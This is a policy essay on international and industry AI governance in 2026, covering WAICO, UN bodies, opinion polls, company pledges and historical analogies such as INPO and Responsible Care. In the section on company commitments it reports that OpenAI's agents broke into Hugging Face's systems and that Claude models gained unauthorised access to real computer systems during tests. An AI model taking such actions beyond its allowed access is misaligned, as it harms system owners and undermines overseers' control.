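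The European Union, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland all opposed the Russian draft, though they had welcomed the panel in February. They were probably voting on who should steer the UN's work on AI, and perhaps on Russia, so the vote doesn't show that support for the panel collapsed. But it shows how little the earlier majority agreed on, since a text that only expressed support for two existing bodies lost the votes of many of their supporters.

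Zambia abstained, saying that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. Its abstention is better evidence of how committed governments are than most of the speeches, because travel for a few dozen delegations is one of the smallest expenses that members of a joint institution could cover.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a more formal body in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, at a ceremony China held in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO operates outside the UN system, although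 the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony, according to Caixin Global (2026).

The first signatories of the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, but no G7 country. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later (央视新闻, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

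China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish WAICO on 6 November (北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026)). A foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify and that WAICO was still in preparation (第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing (Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*). China's ratification is weak evidence of commitment because China proposed the organisation and will host it. Ratification by a country with less to gain, such as Brazil, would be stronger evidence.

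WAICO's stated aims are to expand cooperation on AI, widen access to it, and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI (RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026)). None of these aims obviously requires members to stop doing anything. At the launch, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional blocs such as ASEAN and the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

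A sponsor can keep a body going with benefits like these, as the United States did in the early years of Intelsat. But the benefits give members a reason to stay only if leaving would mean losing them. China could reserve training places for members, but its best-known contribution is open AI models, which people in any country can download. China also bears most of the costs. If it asked the other members to pay for WAICO in proportion to their income, as CERN does, their response would show how committed they are.

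### Fifteen arrangements compared

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO with fourteen other AI arrangements, including laws, declarations and organisations. They scored each arrangement's formal structure by checking whether it had a secretariat, a published charter, rules for voting, its own budget and a clear list of members, and each feature earned one point. WAICO scored 1 out of 5, the same as a declaration by the BRICS group of emerging economies and China's 2023 AI initiative. GPAI, the OECD's AI principles and the Council of Europe's AI convention scored 4, and the EU's AI Act scored 5.

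WAICO's score should now be higher. The signed agreement serves as a charter and the list of founding members defines the membership, so it scores at least 2. If the agreement also provides for a secretariat, a budget and voting rules, as founding treaties usually do, WAICO would score 5 on paper. But the secretariat still has to be built, so a score between 2 and 3 seems fair for the end of 2026.

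Guey and colleagues also measured what each arrangement emphasises. They scored its founding text 0, 0.5 or 1 on several principles and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Scores on the index can range from −2 to +3. WAICO scored +2.0, the UN panel and dialogue 0 and the EU AI Act −2.0. WAICO was the only organisation with both a clearly positive score and membership open to any state. However, the researchers, four of whom work in Beijing, scored WAICO from its founding statement but several of the others from negotiated legal texts, and founding statements tend to be broad and generous. The finding is also less striking than it looks if the index awards points for promises of openness, because the same promise could then raise the score and describe open membership.

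Formal rules and structures are a poor measure of commitment, because a body earns the same point for having a budget rule whether or not anyone pays. GPAI scored 4 even though its funding had been so unreliable that its members merged it into the OECD's work.

### Clubs and open doors

Many Western-led arrangements admit only countries that profess certain values. GPAI's founders declared their support for human rights and shared democratic values. The preamble to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) refers to extending cooperation to other states with the same values. WAICO has no such test. Guey and colleagues see a trade-off in which clubs accept fewer members to stay cohesive, while WAICO accepts weaker common values to include more countries.

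If shared identity sustains commitment, bodies limited to states with shared values should be able to ask more of their members. Guey and colleagues' scores loosely fit this. The four arrangements they class as "values-gated" average 3.5 out of 5 for formal machinery, while the four open to every state average 2, or 3 if WAICO is given all five points. But the values-gated arrangements are mostly older and richer, and two of the four open ones are WAICO as first proposed and the Chinese declaration that preceded it, so the gap may have nothing to do with values.

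Professing the same values is also much weaker than sharing an identity, which would make members accept sacrifices for one another. Several countries have joined both kinds of arrangement. Brazil and Senegal belonged to GPAI and appear among WAICO's first signatories in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on the popular technology site Supercar Blondie. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026. WAICO's members don't act as a bloc either, since Zambia signed the agreement but abstained in the November vote that China and Russia supported. These governments seem to be accumulating memberships, which is sensible when each one requires so little of them.

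When many AI bodies exist, a government that dislikes the rules of one can more easily leave and put its effort into another. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. Brookings views overlapping bodies more favourably, and considers a loose network of them more agile and harder for one interest to capture. That may be true for sharing information and drafting principles, but members would be more likely to keep a promise that hurts them, such as delaying a model, if they had no other body to turn to.

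### Testers, treaty parties and rivals

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes brings together government bodies that test advanced AI models. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members run joint tests and compare methods, which takes scarce expert time. But no institute gains the right to inspect another country's companies, and any member could stop taking part without breaking a treaty.

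The Council of Europe convention goes further because it is a binding treaty, and countries outside Europe can join. It requires its parties to make sure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to report on what they have done. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and a party can leave on three months' notice. But the treaty excludes national defence, and parties needn't apply it to activities that protect national security. They can also apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with companies in some other way. A country with strong data-protection and discrimination laws might ratify and change very little. Downs and colleagues warned about this problem, in which perfect compliance shows only that the treaty was easy to keep.

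The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. The dialogue has the fewest members of any of these bodies and the weakest shared identity, but most leading AI developers are based in those two countries, so their restraint would matter more than that of all WAICO's smaller members combined. Agreeing to talk takes some of each government's officials' time and perhaps draws some criticism at home. Neither government has promised through the dialogue to slow its developers down.

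The table places the bodies on the ladder from forum to federation. Some placements are debatable, especially WAICO's, which will depend on what its members do once it is running.

| Body | Rung | Members | What a member owes | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI before the merger | Forum with expert groups | 29 states | Attendance and voluntary contributions | By withdrawing |
| UN scientific panel | Scientific panel | 40 experts, no states | Nothing beyond ordinary UN dues | A state can only ignore it |
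| UN Global Dialogue | Forum | All 193 UN members | Attendance | By staying away |
| WAICO | Forum with training and aid | 38 founding members | Cooperation, with any dues still unclear | Unclear |
| Network of testing institutes | Forum with joint technical work | 10 at its launch | Experts' time | By stopping work |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Standard-setter | States that ratify | Laws or other measures, and reports | Three months' notice |
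| US–China dialogue | Forum | 2 states | Officials' time | By not turning up |

### Has any member paid a price?

There is no clear case of one of these bodies getting a government to make a sacrifice it didn't want to make. Canada and France paid for GPAI's centres, and China is paying for training, but each wanted influence over a body it had helped to create. The United States lost the vote on the UN panel and gave up nothing. A month earlier, President Trump had ordered it to leave dozens of organisations, including the climate panel on which GPAI's founders modelled their plan, so it clearly doesn't feel bound to stay in scientific bodies it dislikes.

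This evidence doesn't show that the members are uncommitted, because most of the bodies are less than three years old and governments have not yet made promises that would be hard to keep. For the same reason, the record of these bodies can't settle whether a joint institution needs shared identity or public support.

The EU AI Act is the exception among the fifteen arrangements that Guey and colleagues scored. It bans some uses of AI, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Member states have to appoint authorities to enforce it, even against firms they would like to protect, and the European Commission can sue governments that don't. This commitment rests on courts, a single market and habits of compliance that the Union had built over more than sixty years before anyone proposed a law on AI.

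## Do publics support international AI governance, and does their support bind governments?

International AI governance bodies are too new to show whether they need public support, but pollsters have begun to ask people how they want AI governed. Most respondents want regulation, and in several countries they mildly prefer that it be international. Far fewer surveys ask what people would give up for international regulation, or how they would respond to a government that refused it.

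### Choosing between two proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two packages whose features the researchers vary at random. One pair looked like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
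|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

A single answer can't show whether someone picked the first proposal because they wanted safety, government control or national rules. But each person judged nine pairs, and the features were evenly mixed across more than 256,000 proposals. On average, international proposals differed from national ones only in being international, so if people chose them more often, that must be the reason.

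Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. They chose international proposals about three points more often than national ones. These gaps slightly understate people's preferences, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs and the same level in about 43%. When the two proposals differed on purpose, respondents chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time, and when they differed on level, respondents chose the international one about 53% of the time.

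The preference for international rules also varied with the order of the questions. Each person answered questions about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. The preference was 2.8 points stronger when a topic came third than when it came first, a shift about as large as the preference itself. People may have come to favor international rules more as they thought about them, or they may have been getting tired. Either way, few seem to have held a firm opinion beforehand.

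Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Support is therefore missing in the two countries that matter most for restraining AI developers. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade policy, where opinion reflects a country's competitive position. The Chinese answers are harder to interpret, since people in an autocracy may be careful about what they tell a survey company. But the Chinese government both defends national sovereignty and promotes a global AI organisation, so it isn't obvious which answer would have seemed safer.

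Support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare and modest for AI in the workplace and policing. This makes sense because a country that limits its military AI alone may be at a disadvantage. Yet the Council of Europe's AI convention and Russia's draft UN resolution both exclude military AI.

### What the experiment leaves out

The proposals did not name a body, so respondents who liked the "international level" could imagine the United Nations, a club of allies or something better than either. The proposals also did not make anyone choose between an international rule and, for example, a percentage point of economic growth. Respondents who agreed in a separate question that their country should work with others, even if it lost some national sovereignty, had a stronger preference for international rules. But the survey did not test whether people would still support those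 rules after learning that another member had cheated, which is when a commitment is hardest to keep.

On average, people rated even the less popular features above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Many who prefer international rules would probably accept national ones, so a government could satisfy them without joining an international body.

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules that match public preferences are more likely to be followed and to last. They cite other research for this, since their own experiment measures only preferences. They also find that the American approach, which emphasises innovation, markets and national flexibility, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. They regard this mismatch as a risk for governments, but it is also evidence that governments can ignore public preferences, at least for a while.

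### Treaties, pauses and competition with China

The Program for Public Consultation, a polling group at the University of Maryland, came closer to asking about a real commitment by including a proposed treaty in its July 2025 survey, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to CISSM, the university's centre for security studies, 74% of Americans wanted their government to work towards a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents also judged arguments for and against the treaty, including that enemies could gain an advantage. Support was similar among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%), but overall it had fallen from 81% in 2024.

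This is stronger evidence than answers to a general question about cooperation, because people supported enforcement after considering a serious objection. It still doesn't show how many would accept foreign inspectors in American weapons factories.

Support for a pause depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked American adults to choose among four options for AI companies. Thirty percent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report on the poll. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter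 control of AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Many people who would support a pause probably prefer a slowdown when a pollster offers one, though opinion may also have changed between the two polls.

Answers to questions about China are just as sensitive to wording. In a September 2026 YouGov poll of 1,000 registered American voters, 85% chose cooperating with China to reduce AI risks over trying to win the AI race as soon as possible, China Review News Agency reported. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, commissioned the poll with ReThink Media. But Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll chose a careful approach over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Fox question, as she describes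 it, did not offer cooperation with China. Much of the support for cooperation in the YouGov poll may therefore be support for caution.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China. This suggests that some voters would accept a loss for stricter regulation, but the loss was hypothetical and the regulation was American, so the result doesn't show that they would accept the same loss for an international agreement.

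El Balad reported that 81% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll put safety ahead of leading the innovation race, but 69% also called it important to keep competing with China. A president could cite the poll to justify signing an agreement with China or, later, leaving it.

People also trust their own country to regulate AI more than they trust some of the governments that would have to lead an international body. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China (*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). The median for people's own country was 55% (Pew Research Center, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). An AI body led by the United States and China would start with widespread distrust of both, though people might trust them more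 if each could check the other.

### Salience

A majority can influence a government only if enough people act on their opinion. This depends partly on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. For example, someone who tells a pollster that AI needs a treaty may still choose a candidate based on petrol prices.

AI became a bigger issue in the United States during 2026. In an October poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. About two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones, and even more opposed them in their own communities (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans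 say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

This attention has not clearly spread to international governance. Local people can object to a data centre at a planning meeting, but hardly anyone has a similar occasion to argue for an AI inspectorate, because no such body exists and it would probably meet in Geneva or Vienna.

### Elite cues and the confidence gap

People who know little about an issue often form their opinions from elite cues, or signals from politicians, experts and other prominent people they trust. In survey experiments in Germany, Britain and the United States, published in 2021, Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg found that statements by national governments and civil society groups affected people's confidence in international organisations more than statements by the organisations themselves. Criticism also had a stronger effect than praise. A new AI body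 would thus have trouble countering criticism from a hostile government.

American parties do not yet have fixed reputations on AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that few people think either party handles it better, although about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Gallup found that 58% of Democrats but 30% of Republicans wanted to develop AI with a larger group of allies, though just 19% of Republicans wanted the United States to work alone. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. If he campaigned against a particular AI treaty, Republican support for it might fall well below the 75% that a weapons ban had in 2025.

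Leaders tend to think better of international organisations than citizens do. In *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (2022), Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte, Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen compared surveys of leaders and the general public in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. The surveys covered six organisations, including the United Nations, the World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund. Leaders had more confidence than citizens in all six, and this gap appeared in four of the five countries. The researchers linked it partly to differences in political values, trust in national institutions, and whether people identified with the world beyond their own country.

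The confidence gap helps explain how governments can build international bodies that voters care little about, as they did in Europe before referendums made integration contentious. The gap may not extend to AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference between elite and other respondents in their views on international versus national AI rules. But they counted people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job as elite, a category that includes many people with no role in government and few ministers.

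### Ratification

Ratification gives organised minorities another chance to stop an agreement. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 can always block one. When the Senate voted down the nuclear test ban in 1999, polls showed that large majorities of Americans favoured it, but few of them cared enough about it to worry the senators who voted no.

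Organized opposition can help defeat even a treaty that demands little. In December 2012 the US Senate voted 61 to 38 for a United Nations convention on disability rights, five votes short of the two-thirds majority that treaties require. American law already provided most of what the convention required, but home-schooling groups had warned parents that it would threaten their right to decide how to educate disabled children, and many parents called their senators.

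A US president can use executive authority to join an AI agreement without Senate approval. This makes joining easier, but the next president could leave just as easily.

### Do leaders pay for breaking promises?

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the support a leader loses at home by breaking a public commitment. Michael Tomz tested the idea in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He told some Americans about a president who stayed out when one country invaded another, and others about a president who threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The invader succeeded in both stories, but disapproval was 16 percentage points higher for the president who made the empty threat.

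International agreements have less influence on people who already hold strong views on the policy. Stephen Chaudoin found in *Promises or Policies?* (2014) that Americans without firm opinions on trade objected when a leader broke a trade agreement, but that the breach made little difference to those with strong opinions. If AI becomes a major public issue, people may likewise judge a leader more by whether they like the policy than by whether it broke an agreement.

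Historical evidence supports audience costs less than the experiments do. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined American behaviour in international crises and concluded that domestic audiences rarely punish inconsistency for its own sake. In 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, although polls showed that about twice as many Americans opposed the decision as supported it. He lost the 2020 election, mostly over other issues, then won in 2024 and withdrew from the agreement again.

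A leader can also give voters an excuse for breaking a commitment. Experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more forgiving of a president who backed down after citing new information. A president who abandoned an AI agreement could say that intelligence agencies had caught China cheating. Without inspections, voters would have no good way to check that claim.

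### Idle and mobilised opinion

Public support affects a government differently depending on who is prepared to act:

| Situation | What people do | Example | Effect on a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle support | Most approve, but few would change their vote | Paris climate agreement, 2017 | Leaving costs little |
| Mobilised support | A committed group campaigns to stay | Austria and CERN, 2009 | Leaving becomes costly |
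| Mobilised opposition | A committed group campaigns to leave or not to join | US Senate and the disability convention, 2012 | Joining or staying becomes costly |

Mobilised support doesn't always win. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for one the next year. President Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in the 1984 election. He later signed arms-control agreements, but historians disagree about how much the movement influenced him. A small group that wants one specific decision, as the physicists did in Austria, may succeed more easily than a mass movement that wants a new treaty.

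As of late 2026, public support for international AI governance has little effect on what governments do. The United States voted against the appointments to the UN's scientific panel on AI in February, and the government showed no sign of losing domestic support over it. It also had no international commitment on AI to break, so voters could not punish it for a breach. Chinese citizens can't vote their government out, and those in the survey preferred national rules.

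Americans act more readily on their opinions about AI at home, as the fights over data centres show. Campaigners against data centres might later demand an international agreement, but a local ban or a law protecting jobs could satisfy many of them. Organised opposition to international rules has so far come mainly from the Trump administration and from people who fear losing to China. No mass movement has formed against such rules, perhaps only because there is no treaty to oppose.

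A serious accident could quickly change public opinion on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg expect it to behave like opinion on nuclear power, which has been highly sensitive to dramatic events. An accident that affected several countries would probably strengthen demands for common rules, but an attack that people blamed on Chinese AI might make cooperation with China very unpopular.

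## Can rival AI companies keep commitments to one another?

Public opinion has even less direct influence on companies than on governments, because the public cannot vote out an AI developer's leaders. A multi-company AI body (a joint institution or a set of mutual pledges among AI developers) has to rely on other pressures. Profit, reputation, staff opinion, legal liability and the threat of regulation can all deter a company from breaking its word.

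AI companies face conflicting pressures from investors and governments. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Investors who paid that price expect fast growth, though they would lose a great deal if one of the company's models caused a disaster. California's government proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies that month, but President Trump had ruled out federal regulation, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reported.

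California also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). But a lawsuit like this punishes a company for causing harm, so a developer that broke an agreement with its competitors to slow down might never face one if it had no accident.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. To qualify, a company must develop and deploy frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), show a strong commitment to their safety and contribute to the Forum's work. Members have funded safety research and published advice on testing. In 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

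The Forum's founding announcement listed no penalties. The other members could presumably ask a company to leave, but that company would lose little except some goodwill and a source of information. The Forum doesn't inspect its members or tell them when they may train a model, so its survival is weak evidence of their commitment.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds and could revise them without asking the others.

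### From February to the White House

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. In February 2026 the company dropped this unconditional pledge from the policy and no longer promised to pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A player in the repeated game would do the same if its rivals had offered no restraint in return. The change also shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise it made alone, since no rival had standing to object.

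In June, Amodei asked the US government to require testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity testing (Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026)). The 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* that summer.

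On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

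Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry. Federal law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency approves FINRA's rules. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but then went ahead without it, hoping to launch by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). Unless the government later backs the authority, a developer that dislikes its rules will be free to stay out.

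The White House accord of 29 September covered more companies, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document. President Trump called its safety measures "morally binding" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), and the signatories acknowledged that the measures might later become law (Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). That possibility gives a company some reason to comply early, but also a reason to keep the measures easy to meet.

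### What the companies had done by early December

Anthropic kept much of its promise on evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but they could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic couldn't veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators had less access.

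OpenAI began its embedded assessments in November with METR and three other research organisations (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research sent a team of six for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company approves the assessors' staff in many cases (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

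OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi accepted that the programme might satisfy the accord but noted that OpenAI hadn't mentioned Altman's stronger pledge. If so, the accord let OpenAI fall short of that pledge while still appearing to keep its commitments.

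Companies signed several other pledges that year, most of them shallow. In February, they adopted one in New Delhi on usage statistics and tests in more languages (Mint, *AI Summit*, 2026). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a French call that included a promise of shutdown mechanisms, which a French safety group said lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). A British foundation then got several leading developers to sign ten principles for "responsible development" (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

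On 3 December, the accord's signatories met officials and set their first deadlines, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. The main promises then stood as follows:

| Promise | Who made it | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic | METR at work since October, with some exclusions |
| The same | OpenAI | Four assessors, with narrower access |
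| Internal team and outside auditor | Six accord signatories | Due by 31 December |
| Minimum internal standards | Six accord signatories | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Board committee to review compliance | Six accord signatories | Companies "aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 |
| Common standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Delay of at least six weeks in pretraining | Anthropic alone | Just begun |

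Only the last row involves slowing down, and it binds one company.

An outside review had already shown how much a slowdown agreement would depend on access to unreleased models. On 5 November, METR published an eleven-week study of Anthropic, separate from the embedded evaluation. It estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR could see this because it had data on three models that Anthropic had trained between the summer and October but not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that anyone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. A company could therefore break an agreement to slow down for months before its rivals noticed.

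Anthropic redacted much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Less than four weeks after the report, the company announced its delay. The report may have contributed to that decision, which would mean that verification made a promise harder to ignore, but Anthropic faced pressure from several sources that month.

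### The nuclear operators' institute

After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, American nuclear companies had a stronger reason to watch one another, because another accident anywhere could have led the government to close all their reactors. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

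The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other nuclear companies, who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO scores the plant and keeps the report confidential, but at a yearly meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the scores when setting premiums.

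These pressures weren't always enough. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change. In March 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then gave the owner a damning assessment of its management, and early in 1988 the president resigned and the chairman announced his retirement. INPO's inspections had identified the problem, but the owner acted only after the regulator used its power to close the plant.

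Nuclear safety improved. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The regulator was also tightening its rules, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed.

The AI accord has an outside evaluator and a board committee, but no common inspectorate, insurer or regulator backs it. The companies also have less reason to help one another than the nuclear operators of the 1980s did. Most of those operators had local monopolies, so they could show one another how to run a plant without losing customers. An accident at one reactor also threatened all of them, whereas customers who lose faith in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic. A disaster bad enough to discredit every AI developer would give the companies a similar common interest.

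### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. A few years later, the industry's main American trade association made its members adopt the Responsible Care programme, which had codes on pollution, accident prevention and relations with neighbours. At first the programme required no outside audit and set no explicit penalty for companies that did little.

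Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the government's register of toxic emissions. Their method had three main steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, so that a ton of something mild didn't count as much as a ton of something deadly.
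2. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and industry would normally emit, and compared its actual emissions with that figure.
3. They combined the results for each firm and tested whether members of Responsible Care improved faster than non-members.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole became cleaner, so an association that looked only at its own members' falling emissions might have called the programme a success. King and Lenox suspected that companies with poor records could benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it called for.

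The researchers couldn't assign companies to the programme at random, and members differed from other firms in size and in how much they polluted. In a later study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to account for such differences. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Both studies relied on companies' own emissions reports, and the programme may have influenced non-members too, which would make it look less effective than it was. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

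Like the early Responsible Care program, the White House accord lets companies set their own internal standards and states no penalty, but it requires an outside evaluator from the start. The benefit will depend on whether evaluators can publish bad results, as METR did in November. If companies can choose lenient auditors and keep the reports private, outsiders will struggle to tell careless signatories from careful ones.

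### What cartels reveal about rivals' promises

Cartels are agreements in which competitors secretly fix prices or limit output. They are a useful test of commitment because members can't sue one another for cheating, and the public would be angry if it found out. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a research review by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though some collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. This counts against the claim that every joint institution needs shared identity or public support, although executives who meet for years may develop some loyalty to one another.

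New competitors and disagreements about how to adjust to changing conditions broke up cartels more often than cheating did. In the 1990s, European and Japanese manufacturers fixed the price of vitamin C, but Chinese producers outside the cartel expanded and the agreement broke down. An agreement among American AI companies would face a similar problem with Chinese developers, and with any newcomer that could raise enough money for computing power.

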